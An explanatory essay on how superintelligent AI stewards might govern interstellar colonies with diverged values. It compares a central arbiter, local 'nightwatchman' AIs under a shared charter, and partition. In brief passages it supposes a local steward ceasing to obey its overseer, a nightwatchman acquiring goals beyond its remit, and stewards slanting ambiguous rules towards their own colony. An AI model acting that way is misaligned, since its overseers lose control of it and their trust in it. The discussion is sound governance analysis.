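# How an AI steward should serve distant human colonies whose values have diverged

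## The problem: one steward, many distant peoples

Humans may one day settle star systems so far apart that messages between them take years. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task, may look after the settlers. How such an AI should treat settlers whose values have drifted apart is a question in AI governance and political philosophy. The question presupposes that people have built the AI safely and reached the stars. Governing peoples who want different things is an old political problem, but no earlier ruler has faced it across such distances.

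The literature is small. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and counted a friendly superintelligent machine among its possible forms. About two decades later, the AI Futures Project took up the subject in *AI 2040*, a long scenario of how governments might handle advanced AI, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A passing remark in the scenario's supplement on space governance led to *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future.

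### What it means to serve

A steward is a superintelligent AI that is aligned with the people it serves and has enough power to protect them and enforce rules. This excludes AIs that only give advice and powerful AIs with aims of their own. A steward has the power of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a top-level agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Residents may still hardly notice it from day to day if, like a superintelligence Bostrom imagines, it only maintains a few background conditions such as security.

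Stewards and singletons overlap but are not the same. Under Bostrom's definition, a government of Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach, so if two stewards at neighbouring stars did not answer to each other, neither would be a singleton. But Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code that has spread universally as a singleton, so a thousand stewards enforcing the same rules might together qualify.

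Calling an AI "aligned" leaves open what it is aligned with. In a discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum essay on whether property rights would outlast the arrival of superintelligence, one commenter distinguishes an AI that has humanity's interests at heart from one that follows its specification in the spirit its makers intended. Under another proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* calls this an informal account of how humanity could arrive at a specification of morality, so it is not yet a specification.

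When a single people want broadly the same things, these readings usually agree, and a steward would stop a plague under any of them. Once populations have diverged, a specification written on Earth may not cover a way of life that arose centuries later, and the populations may not share a standard for judging their interests. Extrapolation is not guaranteed to resolve this either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who start from different intuitions and find different arguments persuasive could reflect at great length, make no factual or logical mistakes, and still reach different conclusions.

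A steward also has to know whom it serves. A lineage is a human population and its descendants, separated from everyone else by interstellar distance. What a lineage collectively wants can go against the interests of some of its members, most obviously its children. In those cases, serving the lineage is different from serving each person in it.

### Distance, delay and travel

The light delay is the time a message takes to cross a distance at the speed of light. Getting a reply takes twice as long. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4 light-years away, so getting an answer from there takes at least 8 years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a message would take roughly a third of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed to cross it. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away.

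Engineers already deal with a small version of this delay. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way, depending on where the planets are. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, a distance NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* puts at about 26 billion kilometres. Its project manager, Suzy Dodd, said in GB News' *Voyager spacecraft on verge of passing major space milestone* that a greeting sent at 8 on a Monday morning gets a reply at about 8 on Wednesday. The team was dealing with a communications fault on the probe that same week (Gohd 2026, *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*), and any remedy they tried would take at least two days to show a result.

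A probe can tolerate a two-day delay, but delay is a problem for a government because facts change before its instructions arrive. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* concludes that jurisdiction weakens with distance for this reason. A steward ruling on events 10 light-years away works from news that is 10 years old, and its ruling arrives 20 years after the events.

Travel is even slower than communication. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, took 49 years to get as far from Earth as light travels in a day, according to EarthSky's *Voyager 1 reaches 1 light-day from Earth!* (2026). At that average speed, about 1/18,000 that of light, reaching the nearest star would take some 70,000 years. A ship at a tenth of light speed would need about 40 years. Forethought also considers probes that approach the speed of light, which would arrive shortly after the news of their departure.

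Message time limits how soon a steward can learn of something and rule on it, and travel time limits how soon it can deliver medicine, force or anything else material to a colony that lacks it.

### Two colonies and a star between them

The following case is an illustration, not a forecast. Colony A is 10 light-years from the Sun, colony B is 15, and the two are 20 light-years apart. An unsettled system, S, lies midway between them, 10 light-years from each and about 8 from the Sun.

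| Route | Message, one way | Message and reply | Ship at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to A | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| Sun to B | 15 years | 30 years | 150 years |
| A to B | 20 years | 40 years | 200 years |
| A or B to S | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| Sun to S | about 8 years | about 16 years | about 80 years |

Suppose that A sends a steward near the Sun a claim to S, and that B, unaware of this, launches a ship towards S on the same day. The claim arrives in year 10. The steward asks B for its side, the question reaches B in year 25, and the answer gets back in year 40. A ruling sent straight to S arrives in about year 48. That is about half a century before B's ship if the ship flies at a tenth of light speed. At nine tenths of light speed, the ship reaches S in year 11, about a year after the steward receives A's claim.

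The people of A believe that every child must be able to choose a way of life. The people of B engineer their children to be content with assigned roles, so a child meant for reactor maintenance grows up wanting to maintain reactors. Nobody in B is in pain or asks to leave. Both colonies want S, and each would raise children there in its own way.

### How values can be incompatible

The simplest conflict is over resources, where the dispute is about amounts and both sides can come away with something. If A and B each wanted S only for its matter and energy, they could split it, or one could take it and compensate the other with a different star. Division can work very well when one side wants only a limited amount. Forethought gives the example of a majority with ordinary moral views that makes a utopia of the Milky Way, while a minority that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible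 takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly the best future it can imagine. Division works less well when both sides value every extra star as much as the last, because half the stars are then worth only half as much to them as all the stars. The sides may also disagree about what shares are fair. In *AI 2040* people can sell their claims to galaxies, and *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that wealth in one decade would then permanently determine who owns most of the cosmos.

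Other conflicts are over choices that require a common policy because their effects reach everyone. Physicists cannot rule out that an experiment could set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble expanding at light speed destroys all the particles in its path. If A wants to forbid such experiments everywhere and B wants to permit them, they cannot each have their own rule, since a bubble that starts at B would reach A twenty years later. But both colonies would die of a wrong choice, so they have a common interest to bargain from.

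In the remaining kind of conflict, one lineage objects to what the other does at home. A may object to what happens in B's nurseries even though none of it affects A. *Moral Trade* notes that on Earth some people regard abortion as an inalienable right and others as the moral equivalent of murder, and that eating meat also divides people this way. Forethought lists similar dangers from unsupervised colonies: races to grab resources, hazards that can destroy everyone, and suffering within a colony's own borders.

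This last kind is the hardest, first because separation does not remove A's grounds for objecting, even at twenty light-years. Those grounds also make it harder to settle the quarrel over S by dividing the system. B would fill its half with people engineered for their roles, so A has a motive to contest even territory it has no use for. Objections of this sort may come to dominate as settlement spreads. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that people who decide the fate of galaxies they will never visit have little to gain personally, and that most of what they can get from the decision is moral or ideological.

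The economist Amartya Sen published a further, formal difficulty in 1970. His example has one copy of a risqué book and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next like to read it, and least wants it to go unread. If each has the final say over their own reading, Prude chooses not to read the book and Lewd chooses to read it, although both would rather that Prude did. Liberal rights therefore conflict with the Pareto principle, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) states as the rule that if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first. Julian Blau later proved that the conflict requires "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do, such as A's wish concerning B's children.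 A steward that gives each lineage full control at home may therefore produce an outcome that both lineages rank below another it could have produced.

The steward may also lack evidence of a wrong because its victims don't complain. Many groups on Earth ended wrongs against themselves by protest, strikes and persuasion. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that future people could design beings that never complain and truly enjoy a servitude that might still be bad. B's adults will truthfully tell any inspector that they are content.

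A steward could resolve part of the dispute by establishing facts. If A's people suspect that the cheerfulness hides misery, the steward could look for it. But even if it found none, A's people would still object, because they think it is wrong to close off a choice before the child could make it. A ban on slavery wouldn't settle the case either, since someone has to decide whether this is slavery. The supplement to *AI 2040*, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of that work, concedes that advanced AI might need to reflect for some time to find the precise bounds of such terms.

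How much weight a steward should give to what A's people want for B's depends largely on whether B's practice is B's own business or something B does to others. Giving A's wishes no weight is reasonable when they concern something like what a neighbour reads. It is harder to accept when they concern children, who are separate people and have not agreed to the practice. Two observers could agree on every fact about the colony and still disagree about whether the practice is B's own business.

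### Three arrangements

Under a single arbiter, one steward in one place settles disputes and sets policy for every lineage. A and B bring it their claims on S and their quarrel over B's children, and its rulings bind both.

With local stewards, each star system has a resident steward that can act without waiting for messages. The stewards all enforce the same charter, a set of rules that applies regardless of what their own lineages want. The charter's writers decide in advance how a lineage may claim a system like S and whether B may engineer its children, and the stewards at A, B and S apply those decisions.

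Under a partition, the lineages divide stars, matter and energy among themselves, and each governs its own share. S goes to A, to B, or partly to each, and B raises its children as it likes wherever it governs.

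## The case for a single arbiter

A single arbiter that serves both A and B has no stake in S. If each people had its own steward, both stewards could be honest and still disagree about who has the better claim to S, and nobody above them could decide. A single arbiter also applies the same standards to every case, so a colony that won a system under some rule in one century could not escape that rule in the next. Its ruling is final, whereas two equal stewards would need 40 years for each round of argument and could continue indefinitely.

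One arbiter also removes the danger of rivalry between stewards. Any steward strong enough to protect its own people could also threaten their neighbours, whatever it intends. Bostrom lists arms races and races for territory among the problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers might not. He notes that arms races are costly even when no war follows. In a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists with no common authority burn up the resources of space in their hurry to expand. A and B would do this on a small scale if each put energy into a faster ship to reach S. A faster ship would gain them nothing if both expected an arbiter to award S regardless of who arrived first.

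An arbiter could also reach outcomes that self-governing lineages cannot. In Sen's example, it could impose the result that Prude and Lewd both prefer, but only by overruling each person's choice about what to read.

### Competition between lineages

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the most far-reaching argument for central control. Humour, art, friendship and play were useful to our ancestors but may not stay useful. Once minds run on computers and can copy themselves, the most successful kind might be a worker that does nothing but work, or a bundle of software modules with no consciousness. Beings that keep their consciousness and pastimes, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic, might then run out of resources and die out. Or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero, which would still waste most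 of what the future could have held.

One remedy is to prevent the competitors from arising. This would probably require a static society that bans experiment and enhancement, and it would come too late anyway, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure for an advantage. The other remedy is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing minds that outsource their mental functions and subsidising eudaemonic ones.

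A lineage that limited its growth alone would fall behind. Suppose lineage A does so to give its people time for music, while lineage B puts everything into ships. Even if B never attacks anyone, it settles most of the free systems, and the selection that A suppressed at home still operates among colonies. A's people might foresee this and give up their music early. A power without rivals does not face this pressure. It can also allow experiments, because it can step in later if one turns out badly.

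Two things weaken this as a case for an arbiter in one place. First, Bostrom does not claim to know that evolution would take this course by default. Second, the argument requires coordination, which need not come from a central judge. A stable alliance or a self-enforcing moral code would also count as a singleton, and local stewards who all levied the same tax would remove the same competitive pressure. A central arbiter adds judgment in cases that nobody foresaw, and its value depends on how soon it arrives.

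A single arbiter also spreads its mistakes to everyone. When a state on Earth goes wrong, rivals may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run societies may inspire reform. Bostrom warns that none of these corrections would operate inside a bad singleton. A steward is by definition aligned with the people it serves, so it can't be a tyrant, but it can still be wrong. If it misjudged B's way of raising children, every lineage with a similar practice would suffer from the same error. A good singleton could reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but it would give up some of the uniformity that made central rule attractive.

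### Report, judgment, order

To govern a distant colony, an arbiter must receive a report of a problem, decide what to do, and send back an order. A superintelligence might decide in seconds, but it cannot make the messages travel faster. With an arbiter near the Sun, the whole process takes 20 years for A and 30 years for B.

Suppose the area infected by a crop disease doubles every 5 years. At colony A, it doubles four times between the report and the order's arrival, so it is 16 times as large when the order arrives. At colony B, it doubles six times and is 64 times as large. If the remedy has to come by ship at a tenth of light speed, A waits 110 years. That is long enough for 22 doublings, or growth of about four million times, though the disease would have infected all the crops well before then.

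The arbiter can partly correct for the delay. If it knows the doubling time, it can send an order suited to the outbreak it expects in year 20. But it can't know whether the colonists found a cure in year 3, or whether the cure poisoned the soil. The same delay weakens the claim that a singleton can permit experiments and step in later. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads, human minds running on computers, could double in days or less. Even at one doubling a year, the population could grow about a billionfold in thirty years, so the colony would reach the limits of its resources before any order arrived.

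The harm from delay depends on how fast the facts change, so other matters can wait. Colony B may engineer its children in the same way for centuries. A ruling that arrives 30 years after the report would still be based on accurate facts, although a generation would have grown up in the meantime.

### Old news against local bias

Economists have studied a similar choice within firms, where an owner with the right aims but poor information must decide whether to delegate to an employee who knows the situation but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström formulated this as the delegation problem in 1977, and *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) describes it as a trade-off between information and control.

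In a simple model, an arbiter's expected squared error is proportional to its distance from the colony. The best policy for the colony is a number, such as the percentage of its energy that it should keep in reserve. Each year the number changes unpredictably, with variance s², independently of earlier changes. The variances of independent changes add up, so after t years the expected squared difference between the old and new values is ts². When an order from d light-years away takes effect, the news behind it is 2d years old, so the arbiter's expected squared error is 2ds².

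A local steward knows today's value but has a bias b, meaning that it always sets the reserve b points too high or too low. Its squared error is b². The local steward therefore does better whenever

b < s√(2d).

At A, where d = 10 and s = 1, the break-even bias is √20, or about 4.5. A local steward that always sets the reserve three points too high has a squared error of 9, compared with 20 for the arbiter.

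| Distance from the arbiter (light-years) | Age of the news when the order arrives (years) | Break-even bias, with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 10 (colony A) | 20 | 4.5 |
| 15 (colony B) | 30 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 316 |

Distance favours the local steward unless its bias is large, but how strongly depends on the subject. Only unpredictable change counts towards s, so distance hurts an arbiter less if it forecasts well. If the right answer never changes, as many people would say of a ban on torture, s is zero and any local bias favours the arbiter. If the best value keeps returning to a normal level, the arbiter can order that level. Its error then stops growing with distance, and a sufficiently biased local steward does worse at any distance.

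The calculation also assumes that the colony's reports are honest. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) models a superior who seeks advice from a better-informed agent with different aims. The agent slants its advice, so the superior does better to delegate the decision, as long as their aims do not differ too much relative to the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the difference in aims is extreme. The model leaves out communication delay, which adds to the superior's uncertainty and so should strengthen the case for delegation. An honest local steward would not slant its reports, but colonists petitioning a distant arbiter for a star system might.

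So far the policy has affected only the colony that adopts it. Under Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem, if a local service has no effects elsewhere, it is better to let each district choose its own level than to impose one level on all. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) gives the economic reason, which is that local choice fits public services to local tastes and circumstances. The theorem applies to an energy reserve but not to an experiment that risks vacuum decay, because most of the people the experiment could kill live elsewhere.

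*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that leaving decisions to local managers can be best even when coordination matters a great deal. In its model, a company has two divisions whose decisions should suit local conditions and also fit together. Each manager knows the local conditions and favours their own division. As coordination becomes more important, the managers exaggerate more to headquarters because they expect it to impose a compromise. But they listen more carefully to each other, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

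The same paper finds that an independent headquarters works best when managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions and the need for coordination is large. The quarrel over S may well meet both conditions, which would make it the sort of case where an arbiter is most useful. Delay complicates the comparison, since A and B cannot meet quickly as two managers can. But the arbiter cannot connect them any faster, because a message from A to B takes 20 years directly and 25 by way of the Sun.

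### Ruling at a distance

Torres (2018), in an essay for *Nautilus*, argues that no central government could keep order across interstellar space, and treats this as a reason for caution about settling it. In this account, separated peoples come to distrust one another, and each sees the other's defences as preparation for an attack. On Earth, people escape this by setting up what Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan, an authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. But a Leviathan has to act in time, and Torres argues that interstellar distances prevent this. A signal sent in 2018 towards Gliese 581, about 20 light-years away, would arrive in 2038, and by Torres's reckoning a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would arrive in 2098.

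The comparison with police is strong for emergencies but weaker for lawsuits, which often take years on Earth. Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objects that the argument treats very different distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System hardly matter. Delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are, on this view, comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would have at least some of the consequences that Torres predicts.

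Ćirković is not defending a cosmic government. He condemns forcibly suppressing diversity, asks whether King George was justified in denying representation to the New England colonists, and allows that every realistic singleton might be morally repugnant. But his reply does imply that colonies as near as A and B could be governed.

The comparison with empires understates the delay A would face. Seville was almost 5,700 nautical miles from Veracruz, the main port of New Spain, and History Is Now Magazine puts the voyage at about 48 days, before allowing for bad weather, stops for supplies or quarantine. Even without those delays, a letter and its answer took more than three months at sea. A would wait 20 years, about 75 times as long.

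Spain faced a much shorter delay, but the crown still appointed viceroys to stand in for the king in its American colonies instead of sending orders for everything. The historian Alejandro Cañeque cites Juan de Solórzano Pereira, a leading Spanish jurist of the seventeenth century, who explained that viceroys spared people in remote provinces having to seek out a distant king. Subjects had to obey a viceroy even when he exceeded his instructions, though the king might punish him afterwards.

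The historian John Leddy Phelan studied how the crown kept some control over such officials. It used the *residencia*, a judicial review at the end of an official's term, and the *visita*, an inspection. Officials could acknowledge the king's authority but leave an unsuitable order unexecuted, using the formula *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not carry out"). Even a royal inspector could not simply impose reforms. University of Texas Libraries' *Lines of Communication* describes one in New Spain who had to send the king counter-proposals, question and work through local officials, and wait weeks or months for each exchange of letters.

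Spain kept most of this empire for about three centuries, so slow communication did not make central authority impossible. But the crown ruled by giving power to officials on the spot and reviewing how they had used it later. Longer lives would help with the review, since more officials would live to face it, but a plague would still spread just as fast.

A modern study by Huang, Li and colleagues, *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, found a similar pattern at much shorter distances. It examined how China's governments gave up central control of state-owned firms. The farther a firm was from the government that oversaw it, the more likely that government was to decentralise it, particularly where communication was costly. According to a VoxChina summary, distance mattered less in strategic sectors under the central government, where keeping control was more important than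 using local knowledge. An arbiter might likewise keep control of experiments that could kill everyone, even if it had to rule on outdated information. The study shows what governments chose, which is weaker evidence about what worked best.

At distances of thousands of light-years, where Ćirković agrees that delay becomes serious, the closest models come from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer Duncan Forgan asked whether one early civilisation could set the customs of a whole galaxy. These models concern alien civilisations that arise independently, so they apply to human settlers only in part. Forgan's *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, published in 2011, takes each civilisation and the next one to appear, and calculates

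H = c²T² − r²,

where c is the speed of light, T is the time between their appearances and r is the distance between them. If H is negative, the later civilisation can receive interstellar messages before any word from the earlier one arrives, and by then it may have customs of its own. In all 30 runs of a simulation with few civilisations, the chain of influence broke somewhere, even though gaps between appearances reached about 300 million years.

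A follow-up, Forgan's *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), sorted simulated civilisations into groups that could have influenced one another from the start. Most settings produced several groups. A single group formed only when civilisations typically lasted much longer than a million years and all arose fairly close together in time. One very old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest.

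Human colonies start from a better position. No ship can outrun light, so a message from Earth can always reach a new colony by the time its founders arrive, and H is never negative. An arbiter near the Sun could therefore give every lineage the same rules at its founding. Keeping those rules the same is harder. Forgan notes that a group may discard its treaties as its membership and customs change in isolation, and human lineages could do this too. In the models, one early signal is also enough for influence, but governing requires a continuing exchange.

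### Sending the rules ahead

The best reply to all this is that an arbiter can send conditional rules in advance instead of waiting for reports, such as closing the ports if a disease spreads faster than a certain rate, or favoring the earlier claim if two colonies claim the same system. The response then begins as soon as someone in the colony notices the problem, and every lineage still lives under one law. The arbiter can also make a revised rule take effect everywhere at the same time. A revision that leaves the Sun today reaches A in 10 years and B in 15, so the arbiter can set it to begin everywhere in year 15. Across a settled galaxy, this would delay each revision by tens of thousands of years.

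Who decides becomes important when a contract has gaps. As Alonso explains, when a contract can specify the decision for every contingency, the same results are often possible whoever holds formal authority. In the dispute over S, the rules leave a gap. A sends its claim on the day that B launches its ship, and the rule that the earlier claim wins does not settle whether a launch counts as a claim, or what to do about a tie. At nine tenths of light speed, B's ship reaches S in year 11, and something at S has to decide whether to let it land. If the arbiter ruled on A's claim alone, its order would reach S in about year 18. If it first asked B for its side, the order would arrive in about year 48.

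The arbiter could leave less to local judgment. In *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the superior fixes a set of permitted decisions in advance and the agent picks from it. An arbiter could permit the steward at S to turn B's ship away or to let it land for a limited time, but not to grant either side permanent ownership. This limits the damage a biased steward can do, while still letting the steward choose among the permitted decisions.

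A simple machine that followed its instructions literally would avoid bias, but people could get around it. If the rules forbade slavery and defined it as forced labour, B could breed workers who never needed forcing. To apply the rule as its writers meant it, the enforcer has to understand the colony, see through deception, know what the rule is for, and be strong enough to prevail when the colony resists. An AI that can do all this and is aligned with the people it protects is a steward. Even a nightwatchman, a local steward confined to a short list of protective duties, would need this kind of judgment to carry them out.

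An arbiter that sends its rules ahead therefore needs a local steward in every system. It could still amend the rules, settle slow disputes and review what the local stewards had done, much as the Spanish crown reviewed its officials. But if the steward at A stopped obeying, the arbiter would learn of it ten years later, and a ship sent to restore its authority would take another hundred. Until the ship arrived, the arbiter's rulings would take effect at A only if the steward there chose to carry them out.

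## The case for local stewards under shared rules

An arbiter that depends on local stewards in this way could stop ruling and leave each steward to apply a common charter. B could not escape the rules by being far away. A steward at A could stop a forbidden experiment the day it found out, ten years before the news reached the Sun.

Like Torres, Forethought doubts that a distant authority could keep order. It adds that if someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours might not even try to respond, because each would rather strengthen its own defences than send an expedition. After a vacuum decay, nobody would be left to punish or be punished. So enforcement has to prevent the violation, which requires an enforcer who is already present.

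### From the minimal state to the probe

The political philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a night-watchman state in the 1970s. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, enforces their contracts, and keeps the monopoly on force it needs to do so, but it provides no safety net.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) applied the idea to relations between countries. In its scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and either might start a war to avoid losing. Instead they agree on one superintelligent AI whose main job is to keep the peace. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave individual murders to the police. It would block or audit any rival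 superintelligence, and keep improving itself so that it could safely permit stronger AIs over time.

After writing this, Neyman learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, with essentially the same name. Neyman would also have the AI prevent extortion in negotiations and premature claims to space. One commenter objected that such added duties would make the plan unacceptable to the countries that had to agree to it.

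In July 2026, the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* suggested putting a nightwatchman on every probe sent to another star, to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that the team moved such material out of the main text because it feared galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. On 26 August, Forethought expanded the suggestion into a design.

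Neyman's AI would watch one planet during a dangerous transition, after which humanity might form a world government or retire the AI. Forethought's AI would watch every settled star system, possibly for billions of years. Its role is narrower than that of Nozick's state because it leaves ordinary crime to the colonists, but broader because it might collect taxes for projects such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

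### How the design works

Under Forethought's proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a nightwatchman, except probes that pose no threat, such as very slow ones or ones that carry nothing that can replicate itself. The nightwatchman has to be there from the start, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. This may mean postponing settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules, and perhaps until technology is near its limits, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against.

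After arrival, the nightwatchman must stay stronger than anything the colonists build. An overwhelming advantage over a landing party could disappear after a thousand years of industrial growth, so the nightwatchman monitors heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences. It makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.

Every probe the colony sends out must carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the rules spread as far as settlement does without any expedition from the Solar System. The nightwatchman also holds back probes that break rules against racing, such as a limit on how much energy a lineage may use to reach a star first.

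Inside the system, the nightwatchman enforces prohibitions on violating property rights, risking the destruction of the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To enforce them, it or a trusted delegate must be able to audit how people use computers and other resources. B's nurseries would probably not fall under any of these prohibitions, since the engineered children are content, and the nightwatchman would leave the nurseries alone.

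Forethought wants enforcement so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. If each of N systems has a chance p of ever failing, the expected number is Np. If A, B and S each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, that number is 0.003. Forethought writes of billions of galaxies with millions of systems in each, which makes N at least 10¹⁵. To keep the expected number at 0.01, p would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁷. This standard makes sense for vacuum decay, but it is stricter than necessary for failures that harm only the system where they happen.

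Some parts are optional. Lineages could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them, and legitimate authorities could send out changes to the rules. The nightwatchmen could also have an end date. They could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried distant galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after that, but it concedes that nobody would then be preventing suffering within each galaxy. The end date also does little for A and B, because gravity holds the stars of a galaxy together and their colonies will always be within reach of each other.

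A less intrusive design would limit each civilisation to fewer resources than it would need to cause a galactic catastrophe. Jordan Stone considers this in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, the follow-up to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), which argued that a galaxy of independent actors without effective governance would almost inevitably destroy itself. Either a stronger enforcer would uphold the limit, or the civilisations would act together against any that exceeded it. Stone expects the second method to fail, since a few civilisations could decide that the limit was foolish and combine their resources.

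Stone also quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of monitors that are not powerful themselves but raise an alarm when someone starts building dangerous equipment. This would not be enough between A and B, because a ship at a tenth of light speed would bring help more than two centuries after the alarm went out. The alarm would be useful only if someone at B could act on it, and that would be a nightwatchman's job.

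### Thin and thick stewards

The crop disease at A threatens nobody outside the colony and breaks no rule, so a strict nightwatchman, the thin version of a local steward, would do nothing about it. The colonists would have to fight it themselves, with whatever AIs they were allowed to run. A thick version also serves its lineage's own aims, so it would cure the crops, run the hospitals if asked, and help the colony get what it wants from others.

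*Introducing Plan A* describes something close to both the thin and the thick steward. In Alexander's account, once people are confident that AIs are aligned, they hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". Presidents go on making everyday decisions, but the AI that controls the missiles has a thin steward's role: if a president attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons, it refuses. Alexander also expects that countries may implant their own values in their AIs, making them thick stewards that would bargain with one another over any conflicts.

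The thick version has much in its favor. It seems perverse to limit the most capable mind in a star system to guard duty while people die from a disease it could quickly cure. The charter could let a nightwatchman help in emergencies, but someone would have to define an emergency, and a colony that wants more help would argue for a broad definition.

A thick steward becomes a problem when the lineage's aims are worrying. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful. If a few did, others might copy them to show their own devotion, and the practice could spread without anyone planning it. Another reader would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept the same creed for more than a few hundred years, and suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. But past societies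 whose creeds changed had no superintelligence working to prevent it. B's people could ask a thick steward to keep their descendants permanently content with assigned roles, and it might be very good at doing so.

The lineage's wishes may also conflict with the charter. Suppose the charter awards an empty system, S, to whoever launches a probe there first, and the steward at B has to certify B's launch date. The steward is supposed to be on the side of B's people, who want S, but they may lose it if the steward certifies the date honestly.

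A steward that always put the charter first and the lineage second would not forge the date. But this priority gives little guidance when the charter is ambiguous, for example about whether a launch counts if the probe carries only a camera. A steward that wants B to win may sincerely favour the reading that helps B, while the steward at A sincerely favours the opposite one, and neither has disobeyed the charter. The priority also gives colonists a reason to hide things from their steward, as patients might from a doctor who was also a police officer.

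A colony could avoid much of this by separating the jobs. A nightwatchman would enforce the charter, and weaker AIs would cure the crops and argue B's case for S. Neyman suggests a further division on Earth, in which one AI decides what the peace requires, a second checks that the decision is within its remit, and a third carries it out. One drawback is that the AIs most devoted to the lineage must always be weaker than the nightwatchman, which is not, though Neyman's idea of a rising limit would let them improve. The nightwatchman also might not be neutral. One commenter on Neyman's proposal points to evidence that training an AI for one purpose can affect its other values, and concludes that a nightwatchman would probably acquire goals beyond its job.

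Neyman also considers letting two powers each build a nightwatchman. The American one might watch most of the world while the Chinese one watched the United States and its allies. If China then moved to invade Taiwan, the American nightwatchman might try to stop the invasion while the Chinese one tried to stop the American one. Neyman leaves open how to resolve this. A and B would face the same problem if each had a loyal steward at S.

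### Who gets S?

Suppose A launches a probe to S in year 0 and B launches one in year 5. Each probe carries a steward and travels at half the speed of light, and each colony announces its launch by radio.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A launches its probe |
| 5 | B launches its probe, unaware of A's |
| 15 | News of A's launch reaches B's probe, halfway to S |
| about 17 | News of B's launch reaches A's probe |
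| 20 | A's probe arrives at S; news of its launch reaches B |
| 25 | B's probe arrives at S; news of its launch reaches A |
| 30 | A recall order that B sent in year 20 reaches S |

The steward at B could not have prevented this. It must stop probes that would take what belongs to others, but in year 5 it could not have known about A's claim. Any two launches less than 20 years apart have this problem. If B had waited until year 21, its steward would have known about A's probe and could have kept B's on the ground. The colonies cannot resolve the conflict in time either, because B's recall order arrives five years after its probe. Only the stewards on the probes know about both launches before they arrive.

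The two stewards at S can settle the claim if the charter contains a rule for it. Suppose the rule gives S to the colony that launched first. Each probe carries a certificate from its home steward stating its launch date. When B's probe arrives in year 25, the two stewards compare certificates and both conclude that S belongs to A. B's probe can then refuel and go on to another star. Word of the outcome reaches both colonies in year 35. If the stewards had asked their colonies what to do, the answers would have arrived in year 45, and they might have disagreed. An arbiter near the Sun could have replied by about year 41.

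The charter has to specify whose clocks determine the order of the launches, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about it. Light takes 20 years to travel from A to B, and the launches are only 5 years apart, so under relativity they have no absolute order. By clocks at rest relative to the stars, A launched first. An observer on A's probe, moving towards B at half the speed of light, would calculate that B launched almost six years before A, even after allowing for the time the light took to arrive.

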